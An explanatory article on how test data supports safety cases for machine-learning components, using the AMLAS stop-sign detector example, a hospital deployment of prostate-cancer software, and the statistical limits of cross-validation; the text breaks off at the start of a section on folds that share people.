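# Test data and evidence in safety cases for machine learning systems

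## What is a safety case for a learned system?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer or operator of a hazardous system writes one to persuade someone, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that the system can go into service. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, rail, defence and aerospace, and several safety standards and regulations require them.

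Some of these systems now contain components made by machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the component from examples instead of an engineer programming it line by line. The object detector in a self-driving car and the software that marks possible tumours on a scan are both learned components. Much of the evidence that a learned component is safe consists of its results on data, so the safety case depends on where those data came from and what they share with the data the component learned from.

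### Claims, argument and evidence

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a camera-based detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. The engineers first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Then they estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, how many video frames will show each sign, and how far away the car must detect a sign to stop without braking hard. From these figures they derive the requirement that the detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

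The claim is that the detector meets this requirement. The evidence might be a test report showing that the detector found the signs in 97% of frames. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it needs further claims: that the test images are adequate for the roads the car will use, that the computer that ran the test behaves like the one in the car, and that the testing was independent of the development. Paterson and colleagues include all of these in the argument alongside the test result, because without them the 97% figure applies only to the test images.

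The wording of a claim also decides what counts as evidence for it. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty entirely, and so lets cars drive through junctions without stopping, can score the same 95% as one that detects every sign but misses each in one frame out of twenty.

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them, usually in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s and is now maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle (a "goal") holds a claim, a parallelogram (a "strategy") describes the step from a claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and a circle (a "solution") points to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and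 the assumptions behind it, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. For the stop-sign detector, one assumption is that the earlier hazard analysis found the right safety requirements. Arrows link each claim to its support, and the rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself. The diagram helps readers see which step to challenge, but as SCSC points out, drawing it does not make the argument true.

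### What changes when a component learns

For ordinary software, an engineer turns each requirement into a detailed specification, a programmer writes code to match, and a reviewer can find and read the lines that implement each requirement. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a stop sign. A high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers, and no one knows how to state, in terms of those numbers, what every faded, tilted or half-hidden sign has in common.

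Developers supply examples instead. In supervised learning, which most safety work on learned components considers, each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its right answer. For instance, x might be an image and y the position and type of each sign in it. The developers assume that some unknown function f links inputs to answers. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's function h comes close to f on the examples. The developers also want h to stay close to f on inputs outside the examples. Engineers call this generalisation, and a good fit to the examples does not guarantee it.

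Paterson and colleagues observe that representative data sets therefore replace much of the written specification. Reviewers can still inspect the training code and the conventional software around the model, but no individual parameter corresponds to the requirement about 80 metres. Testing against data has to provide the evidence that code review and requirements tracing provide for conventional software.

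In a learned system, the training examples act as the specification, and more examples act as the test. If the developers never filmed in fog, the model could not learn about fog, and a test set taken from the same footage will not expose the gap. Testers of conventional software can at least check it against a requirement that somebody wrote down separately.

Aviation faced the same difficulty. NASA slides on trustworthy AI list the main challenges behind the first machine-learning guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They include adapting assurance frameworks to cover learning processes and managing the correctness and completeness of data sets. EASA now treats "learning assurance" as a foundation concept for using machine-learning components in aircraft and air-traffic systems.

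### Training, tuning and test data

Developers divide their data into training, tuning and test sets. The algorithm learns the model's parameters from the training set, and developers use the tuning set to choose between models and settings. They hold out the test set from both steps and use it to measure the finished model. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, defines the same three sets in its glossary and says that test data for medical products should be independent of the other two.

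Training data make a poor test because a model can fit the random quirks of its training examples, a fault called overfitting, and then score better on them than on other data. Tuning data should also be kept separate from test data, because the model that scores best on them may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose a team trains twenty models, each of which would be right 90% of the time in the long run, and tries them all on the same 100 tuning images. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 95% by luck, and the team will pick that one. Its true accuracy is still 90%, and the team can measure it fairly only on images that played no part in the choice.

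How developers use a data set matters more than what they call it. Paterson and colleagues describe "internal test data", on which a team compares candidate models before release. These are tuning data, because the team uses the results to help choose which candidate goes forward. Their "verification data" are the held-out test set, because the model is tested on them only after the development team has judged it fit for release.

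The most confusing term is "validation". Machine-learning texts usually call the data used to tune a model the "validation set". Medical regulators use the word for a much later and more consequential step. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, uses the legal definition: confirmation, through examination and objective evidence, that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements of its specific intended use.

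The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators working towards common approaches, warned about this clash in 2022. Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, repeats the warning that "validation" has "conflicting interpretations" and says that everyone who makes, regulates or uses these devices needs to know this. The forum would prefer device makers not to use the word for training and tuning at all. This advice is sound because a developer who reports 97% "validation accuracy" may mean the score on the images used to select the model, while an assessor may read it as a finding about whether the device is fit for use.

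In safety engineering, verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users and environment need. Suppose the stop-sign detector passes verification by finding signs in 96% of frames within 80 metres. If the car needs 120 metres to stop on a wet downhill road, the requirement was wrong, and validation should reveal that.

### Conditions of use

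A safety claim holds only under certain conditions. An operational design domain sets out the conditions under which a system is meant to work, which for a car might include types of road, speeds, weather and light. Paterson and colleagues sketch part of one for the stop-sign detector, with four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These six features give 1,728 combinations. Some of these combinations cannot occur, but the list also leaves out other conditions, such as snow and a dirty lens.

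The domain is part of the safety case's context, and tests run within it support claims about how the system behaves there. The idea also applies outside cars. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues) places the definition of an operational design domain at the centre of EASA's learning assurance. Makers of medical devices do something similar when they specify an intended use, a patient population and a setting.

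A test result may not hold in use, even if the system stays inside the domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. Write e(c) for the rate at which the detector misses signs in condition c, and p(c) for the share of test frames that show that condition. The miss rate in the test is the sum of p(c) × e(c) over all conditions. On the road the shares are different, say q(c), and the miss rate is the sum of q(c) × e(c).

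Suppose the detector misses signs in 2% of clear frames and 20% of foggy ones, and that 5% of the test frames are foggy. The overall miss rate on the test set is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, well within the 5% that the requirement allows. In a valley where 40% of frames are foggy, the miss rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. The claim is therefore false in that valley, even though the model and the domain have not changed.

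Developers who have measured e(c) for each condition can redo this sum for any valley. The problem is harder when the error rates themselves change, because of a new camera or a condition that nobody recorded. Under the term "data drift", the FDA glossary lists typical causes in medicine: differences between medical practices, and changes over time in patients, disease trends and data collection methods.

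### Four degrees of separation

A test can catch a fault in the development data only if the test does not share that fault. Evidence can have four degrees of independence from the training data: different records; different people, drives or sites; a different source; and a different kind of evidence.

Test data must at least contain different records from the training data. Guidance in the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be "disjoint from the learning data", which in its plain sense means that no example appears in both. With video, data can meet this requirement and still be nearly identical. At 50 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, a car moves less than half a metre between frames. If a developer put the odd-numbered frames into the training data and the even-numbered ones into the test set, no frame would appear twice, but the training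 data would include practically every test sign, photographed from about half a metre further away or nearer.

The remedy is to put all the data from a given person, drive or site, such as every scan of one patient, in either the development set or the test set. Healthcare IT News' *FDA releases ML practice guidelines* quotes a set of principles for medical machine learning under which developers should consider "all potential sources of dependence, including patient, data acquisition, and site factors". Splitting the data this way stops a model from scoring better on the test because it recognises a particular patient or street corner from development. The two sets are still linked in other ways, because one team chose all the sites, bought the cameras and instructed the people who labelled the images, and that team's habits will affect both sets.

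External data, which come from a different source such as another hospital, region, fleet or period, have fewer of these links to the training data. A hospital counts as a different source if it has its own scanners, staff and procedures. If it collected scans for the developer under the developer's protocol, it is a held-out site, which belongs to the previous degree. IMDRF describes "external validation" as a check on whether performance generalises beyond the training environment, which suggests external data. However, its example is a data set "separate from training data", and a developer could meet that description with different records from the same source. Even external data may have something in common with the training data. If the training and test hospitals label scans by the same mistaken convention, a model that has learned the mistake will score well at both.

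A safety case can also use evidence other than scores on labelled examples, such as a mathematical proof about the model or a study of what happens when people use the whole device. IMDRF distinguishes external validation of a model from clinical evaluation, which also covers the intended user and the workflow. In an automated insulin system, for example, the model may predict blood glucose, while the clinical evaluation may measure whether patients' outcomes improved.

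Even a mathematical proof about a learned system can still depend on test data. Paterson and colleagues describe a method that can prove that fog below a certain density will not cause a misclassification. The guarantee covers only the images in the verification set, so it has the same gaps as that set, and it applies to real fog only if the mathematical model of fog is realistic. They add that such methods do not yet scale to the neural networks used in many industrial applications.

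The first three degrees are roughly ordered, since data from another source will normally involve other people and other records. The fourth is separate from that order. A proof about a detector's behaviour in fog has no bearing on whether a detector trained on one country's signs will recognise another's, and a developer may need both kinds of evidence or only one.

How separate the test data must be from the training data depends largely on how widely the safety claim applies. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform on next month's patients, with the same scanner and staff, can learn a good deal from other patients in its own archive. A manufacturer that claims the model is safe for every hospital that buys the device cannot base the claim on that archive. Testing on data from other hospitals is expensive, however, because someone has to find the hospitals, obtain their data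 and establish the correct answers afresh.

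## How does the data part of a safety case work in practice?

The stop-sign detector comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method researchers at the University of York developed for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. The six stages of AMLAS are scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers collect evidence and fill in a template argument written in Goal Structuring Notation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 items of evidence from the full process.

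The detector is only an illustration, so it has no real test results. But Paterson and colleagues describe its requirements and data in enough detail for a reader to check whether the argument holds.

### From stopping the car to scoring the model

The detector must meet three safety requirements. First, it must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Second, the chance of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met this limit would still report a false sign about eighteen times a minute, so the car's decision software has to wait until the detector has reported a sign in several frames. Third, the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, since a misplaced sign may seem to apply to the wrong road.

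These requirements are about distances and roads, but the detector only draws labelled boxes on an image. The engineers therefore translate them into a requirement that the model's mean average precision be at least 0.90.

A tester calculates this score by comparing each box from the detector with the box a person drew around the real sign. Their agreement is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector draws one of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.

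The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the tester sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering this threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over all object classes, so the two are equal for stop signs alone.

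An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the safety requirements. A detector could find the sign in 92% of frames, miss it in the rest at every confidence level, and never raise a false alarm. Its average precision would be 0.92, which passes, but it would fail the 95% requirement. A detector could also fail on position. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, a box whose sides are 10% too short makes a sign 80 metres away seem about 9 metres further off, even though its IoU is still 0.81.

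Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justifying, and propose to show that a box that fails the model requirement would also fail the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box that fails the distance requirement also fails the model requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance tests but still behave in unintended ways. It would be safer to measure misses, false alarms and position errors directly on the test images, and to report mean average precision alongside them.

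A second model requirement, for robustness, is that the detector must keep its score of 0.90 across the six features of its operational design domain, such as rain, fog and glare. The wording doesn't specify whether this means every combination of features or each feature in turn. Changing one feature at a time from a clear day gives 16 conditions to test, while there are 1,728 combinations. The difference matters because a detector may work in fog alone and with a half-hidden sign alone but fail when the two occur together.

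### Five requirements on the data

The engineers next use four criteria to decide what the data must be like. Relevance is how well the data match the system and the place where it will operate. Completeness is how fully they cover the conditions of use. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data, and balance concerns the number of examples of each class. For the stop-sign detector, these criteria lead to five requirements.

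| Criterion | Requirement | What the team offers as support |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | All signs in the images exist on UK roads | Images from Germany, minus those showing irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers and random checks of their boxes |
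| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, the UK's road rules | Rare wildlife signs merged into one class, surplus speed signs left out |
| Completeness | Examples of each viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images to make up for too little heavy rain |

The number of combinations that complete data must cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that, for most practical systems, the team cannot fill every gap, but they expect it to identify the gaps and explain why the system is safe despite them.

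A dataset with balanced classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected that imbalance.

The support for the balance requirement is weak. The requirement demands equal numbers of every sign, but by merging the wildlife signs the team equalises the classes instead. It is also unclear why a stop-sign detector needs as many deer warnings as stop signs. Images of things it might mistake for a stop sign, such as red advertising boards, would improve safety more. Paterson and colleagues themselves list the safety justification of the data criteria as an open question. An assessor should also query the labelling evidence. The requirement is about signs, but the evidence, probably by mistake,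 describes training people to label partly hidden vehicles.

### Who sees which data, and when

AMLAS divides the data into three sets: development data, internal test data and verification data. Developers train and tune models freely on the development data. If no model does well enough on the internal test data, they can go back and make more. The verification data is the held-out test set, used only when a model is ready for release.

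In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues have a separate assurance team build this third set and withhold it from the developers until the final model exists. The reason, Hawkins and colleagues explain, is that developers can always find a model that gets a particular image right, for instance by adding that image to the training data, without fixing the wider fault that the image exposed. Developers who learn that the detector fails in low sun can film more scenes in low sun, but if they receive the twelve failing images, they may fix only those.

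Verification data has to be collected independently as well as stored separately, because the developers' habits would otherwise shape both the development and verification sets. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to think differently from the developers and look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The more critical the model is, the greater the separation should be, and it may require different engineers, teams or organisations. A verification log records how the team kept the data from the developers.

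The log should also cover any earlier model that the developers build on. The stop-sign team plans to start from a network that was previously used in an autonomous truck. If the truck's training images include the roads in the verification data, the network has already learned from those roads, even if the current developers have never seen them.

Paterson and colleagues require verification data to be accurate and relevant, but not balanced or complete. Development data need balance and coverage because a model may perform poorly on cases that are rare in its training data. Verification data are not used for training, so testers can concentrate on difficult cases. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in low light. Hawkins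 and colleagues describe an even rarer scene, in which a car drives with its high beams on through fog and rain on an icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. A developer would be unlikely to record this scene when collecting data from normal driving, although it is within the car's operational design domain.

A deliberately hard test set doesn't measure how often the detector will fail on the road. The detector misses 2.9% of signs when 5% of frames are foggy, but it would miss 11% if half the verification frames were foggy. Before testers make any claim about a road, they have to reweight the results by how common each condition is on that road.

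AMLAS's template for the data argument claims that all three data sets meet all four criteria, but the hard verification set will not meet the criteria for balance and completeness. The writer of the safety case therefore has to limit those two claims to the development and internal test data.

### The verification argument, claim by claim

At the top of the verification argument is the claim that the model satisfies one of its safety requirements, such as a mean average precision of at least 0.90. When the evidence comes from testing, four claims support it:

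- The verification was independent of the development. The log of who handled the data supports this.
- The results show that the model met the requirement on the verification data. The test report supports this.
- The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the place where the system will operate. A written justification supports this.
- The test platform is sufficiently representative of the one in the car.

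Engineers can add a mathematical proof as a further branch, with its own supporting claims.

The claim about the platform can be false for ordinary reasons. In the example, the developers use one software library and the car uses a lighter version, which stores the model's parameters with less precision and may make the model perform worse. The remedy is to repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

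It is harder to show that the test data is sufficient, because no test result can settle the question. The word "intent" makes the claim demanding. The stop-sign requirement is intended to make the car stop, so the verification data should include whole approaches to junctions. Unconnected frames would not reveal that the detector misses a sign all the way from 80 metres to the line.

The fog test shows how evidence can fall short of a claim. The team wants to show that the detector is at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a highly competent human driver. Its test adds simulated fog until mean average precision drops below 0.90, which happens at level 0.5 in an illustrative graph. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the detector is robust enough if fog never exceeds that level in normal operation. However, the test involves no human drivers, and an assessor cannot tell how far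 someone could see at level 0.5. The team would need to convert the scale into metres of visibility and show the same foggy scenes to people.

### A different camera and German roads

The example is weakest in its support for the two relevance requirements. Two cameras with the same resolution are not necessarily equivalent. Suppose both produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but one has a 60-degree field of view and the other 90 degrees. A sign 75 centimetres across and 80 metres ahead is about 16 pixels wide in the first image and 9 in the second. The cameras may also differ in how they handle darkness, glare and motion, and the term "comparable" performance doesn't specify which of these, if any, were compared.

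Hawkins and colleagues allow teams to collect data from a system close to the intended one if they record and justify the compromise. Here the team could mount both cameras on one car, drive the same roads by day, at night and into low sun, and run the detector on both sets of images. The substitution would be acceptable if any difference in misses were smaller than the margin by which the detector passes.

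Removing irrelevant signs from the German images solves only part of the other problem. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, but British give-way signs carry words that German ones lack. Mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign is one of the dangerous errors that Paterson and colleagues name. Removing German signs doesn't add the missing British ones, so the team cannot meet its own requirement for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Germans also drive on the right, so most signs appear on the other side of the image. Flipping the images would correct this but reverse the lettering.

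Hawkins and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine, in which developers use data from US hospitals for a UK system. The developers would have to state how patients, policies and equipment differ between the countries and how those differences affect the validity of the data. A similar analysis might justify training the detector on the German images. If those images turn out to represent British roads poorly, a good verification test will expose the problem before the car enters service.

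Using German images for verification is much harder to defend, because they would differ from British roads in the same ways as the training images, and the test could miss the resulting errors. The verification data should consist mainly of images taken on British roads with the car's own camera. German footage could still help with rare conditions such as dense fog, if the team first showed that the detector performs equally well in both countries in ordinary weather.

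### Searching for defects

A team also needs a way to decide which hard cases to collect. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapt one from conventional software testing, where a good test case has a good chance of revealing a defect with reasonable effort. Testers choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of weather conditions, and identify the kind of defect it could expose. If the data fall short on that measure, the testers add new examples and run the model on them. A drop in performance indicates that the new examples are useful test cases. The testers can then repeat the process with another measure, aimed at another kind of defect.

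Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recogniser, using a German collection of traffic-sign images. The recogniser missed 3.33% of stop signs at first. The collection had no label for snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. Snow is also missing from AMLAS's list of conditions for the stop-sign detector, so a team could test every combination on that list and never find such a weakness.

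In a second trial, on software that identifies railway track, the test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. Such high coverage is weak evidence if the labels leave out something important, and these did not include fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the images, the model's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

Sahu and Carlan altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones, and they leave open whether synthetic images can serve as test data. In one experiment they generated images to trigger patterns of activity in the network that the ordinary test images had not, and the recogniser missed 98.33% of the stop signs. This result reveals little about driving unless such images resemble something a car could encounter on the road. Choosing cases because the current model fails them also makes the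 test set specific to that model. Hard cases that it passes are worth keeping, because they support the safety claim and the next version may fail them.

### What a hospital found in use

Testers can only choose cases for the hazards they have thought of. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examined the use of Paige Prostate Suite in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The software detects and grades cancer on images of prostate biopsies. Paterson and colleagues describe this work as an application of AMLAS, but Jia and colleagues present it as their own method, which starts from the hospital's workflow, and mention AMLAS only as related work. Two of the seven authors have worked for Paige.

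They identified eight hazards. Four were more precise versions of a general entry in the hazard list from development, false measurement or grading of cancer. One arose because the hospital used the detection and grading tools together, so the software's grade could differ from the pathologist's. The other three concerned the tissue map, an overlay that fades out the areas the software does not mark as suspicious. The FDA-approved version did not have this map. In one of these hazards, the software correctly flags a slide as cancerous but the map shows only part of the tumour.

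Ordinary test data could easily miss that error. Paige trained the detection model on labels that recorded only whether each whole slide was cancerous or benign. If the test set had the same kind of label, the slide would count as a success however much of the tumour the map left out. To measure the hazard, testers need slides with the tumour outlined. The software also calculates tumour length from the map, so an incomplete map gives a wrong length.

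Such errors can affect a diagnosis. In an earlier study, before Paige added the map, the software correctly classified a slide as cancerous but pointed to a benign spot. One pathologist, who had also classified the slide correctly, looked at the spot and changed their diagnosis to benign. During the hospital deployment, the software again flagged a cancerous slide and pointed to benign tissue, but the map also highlighted the real tumour, which was 0.6 millimetres long.

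Paterson and colleagues report that the new hazards led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis, which is part of the first stage of AMLAS. A new hazard may lead to new safety requirements, which may need different labels and test data. Jia and colleagues could not calculate how often each hazard occurs, so their risk ratings rest on the judgement of clinical, AI and safety specialists. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports the wider trial, in which pathologists at three NHS trusts used the software on biopsies from more than 1,000 men. The trial supports a claim about pathologists and software working together rather than a claim about the accuracy of the map.

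### Models outside the method

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Paterson and colleagues set aside generative models, such as large language models. The method needs a defined task and a list of operating conditions, and a model that can answer almost any question has no obvious equivalent of "any stop sign within 80 metres". Other researchers are extending the approach to some of the systems it leaves out. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) provides argument templates for driving models that combine vision, language and action.

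## What can cross-validation establish, and what can it not?

AMLAS calls for three separate data sets. A team with a million video frames can supply them, but a hospital with scans from 40 patients with a rare disease cannot. If the hospital holds out eight patients for testing, one error changes the test score by 12.5 percentage points, and only 32 patients remain for training. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. A team divides one data set into parts and repeatedly trains on some parts and tests on the rest, so every example is used for both training and testing.

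### The k-fold procedure

In the usual form, the team divides its data into k equal parts, called folds. With 1,000 labelled images and ten folds, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the images and divide them into ten folds of 100.
2. Set one fold aside, train a model on the other 900 images, and record its error on each of the 100.
3. Do the same for each of the other nine folds, training a new model from scratch each time.
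4. Average the 1,000 errors.
5. Train the final model on all 1,000 images.

Write e(i) for the error on example i of the model trained without i's fold. The estimate for n examples is then

CV = [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(n)] / n

For a classifier, e(i) is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so CV is the share of wrong answers. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case where k equals n, so each fold holds one example.

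Cross-validation grew out of simple data splitting, which *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) traces to an educational study of 1931. In 1968 Mosteller and Tukey described leaving out one case at a time, which they said "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone used the method both to choose a predictor and to assess the choice, and Geisser independently arrived at the same way of choosing. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation" because he thought the latter had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

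### Which error the estimate describes

The procedure never tests the model from step 5, which is the one that goes into service. It tests ten other models, each trained on 900 images instead of 1,000. Because these models learn from less data, the procedure usually overestimates the final model's error slightly, which is better for a safety case than underestimating it.

There is another gap between the stand-ins and the final model. Suppose 100 teams each collect 1,000 images from the same roads and train a detector the same way. Some collect more useful images than others, so their detectors might miss from 3% to 7% of signs, with an average of 5%. A safety case needs the figure for the one detector that will be in the car. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation estimates the average better than it estimates the figure for that one detector.

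They prove this for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy data. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data points and the line, while the true error depends on the line's coefficients. For given inputs and normally distributed noise, the residuals and the coefficients are statistically independent, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular line came out well or badly. A team would know just as much about its own model if it replaced its cross-validation result with one from a second data set with the same inputs and fresh noise.

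The proof covers only linear models, and the difference between the two errors matters less as the data grow if the number of parameters stays fixed. But simulations with other classifiers led to similar advice. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends k-fold cross-validation for judging a method of building classifiers, but warns that using it to estimate the error of one trained classifier "is problematic and should not be attempted".

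A held-out test set measures the finished model's performance, provided the team doesn't change the model afterwards. Teams often want to add the test images to the training data and retrain, since more data usually help. Bates and colleagues consider the effect on the error bars too small to worry about in practice, but nobody has tested the retrained model.

### Why the error bars are too narrow

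A team that reports an error rate of 5% on 1,000 examples should also report how far off that figure could be. The usual calculation treats the 1,000 results as independent. It gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 3.6% to 6.4%.

But the errors are not independent. All the images in a fold face the same model, and any two of the ten models share 800 of their 900 training images. Each image also helps to train the nine models that the team tests on other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the estimate into three terms:

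variance of CV = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here m is the number of examples in a fold, σ² is the variance of a single error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual calculation keeps only the first term. Even tiny covariances can matter, because each error is paired with 999 others. In the example, a correlation of 0.002 between every pair would triple the variance and widen the interval to between 2.7% and 7.3%. A detector that seemed comfortably within a 7% limit might in fact exceed it.

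Bengio and Grandvalet's main theorem is that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data from a single run of cross-validation. If the shared training images raise all the errors together, the results look just like those of a method with a higher true error rate. Bengio and Grandvalet add that reshuffling the images and repeating the procedure does not solve the problem, because the new runs use the same data and so are not independent of the first.

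Bates and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 90 examples of 1,000 features each, only four of which influenced the answer. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. *Validating the validation*, a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, cites simulations in which error bars based on the spread of scores between folds were also considerably too small.

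Bates and colleagues propose running cross-validation on many subsets of the data and using the results to estimate the uncertainty. In many of their examples, the resulting intervals came close to their stated reliability. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a single run. Unless a team has done something similar, an assessor should treat the margin of error on a cross-validation score as a minimum.

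### The luck of the best model

Developers usually cross-validate many settings and keep the one with the lowest error, so its score is partly luck, as it is on tuning data. Suppose 100 classifiers guess at random between two equally common answers, and a team scores each on 50 cases. A classifier gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.54. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier should get about 25 + 2.5 × 3.54 ≈ 34 right. Its measured accuracy would be 68%, even though it will be right half the time on new cases.

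Cross-validation can underestimate a model's error if developers also use it to choose the model's settings. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets for each test. Each had 40 samples with 6,000 simulated gene measurements, divided into two classes that did not really differ. They trained two kinds of classifier and chose the settings with the lowest cross-validation error, which averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. On 20,000 fresh samples, both were wrong 50% of the time. For more than a fifth of the data sets, the cross-validation estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

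Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple argument. If s settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that the lowest estimate falls below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^s, which is 99.9% for ten settings. This assumes the estimates are independent. Estimates from the same data usually rise and fall together somewhat, so the real chance is lower, but choosing the lowest still biases the result downwards.

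The bias can be even larger if developers use the whole data set to pick the most promising genes before cross-validating. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which this produced error estimates close to zero on data with no real difference between the classes. Selecting genes this way is a form of leakage, since the held-out samples have already influenced the model.

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection process within each fold. Varma and Simon set aside one of the 40 samples and ran ten-fold cross-validation on the other 39 to find the best setting. They then trained a classifier on those 39 with that setting, tested it on the held-out sample, and repeated this for every sample. On pure noise, the average error estimate was 54.2%, against a true error of 50%. When ten genes differed between the classes, the average estimate was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. *Cross-validation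 pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone had already described the same procedure in 1974.

Varma and Simon attribute the small excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain the result on noise, where the true error is 50% regardless of the amount of training data. A more likely cause is that removing a sample leaves its class outnumbered 20 to 19, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer.

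How much the bias matters depends on how noisy the selection is. In *Overfitting in Model Selection and Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared tuning once on all the data with tuning separately inside each fold, on 13 standard data sets. Tuning once gave a lower estimated error on every data set, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. These gaps are far smaller than the 12 points on pure noise, but they can still change which model ranks first. Three algorithms performed about equally well in a fair comparison, but one came out significantly better than the other two when Cawley and Talbot evaluated it with a popular shortcut, which reuses settings tuned on the first few splits. They call this difference "entirely spurious". The shortcut also most favoured the least reliable tuning methods, so a team that relies on it may pick a model because its tuning was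 poor.

Nested cross-validation with ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 20 settings requires 2,010 training runs, which is easy for a small gene classifier but impractical for a neural network that takes days to train. A held-out test set avoids the same bias with far less computing. In the simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, performance estimates from both nested cross-validation and a simple split into training and test data stayed at chance level on noise at every sample size.

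### Folds that share people

Shuffling examples into folds makes sense if the examples were sampled independently, but records from the same patient or frames from the same drive were not.

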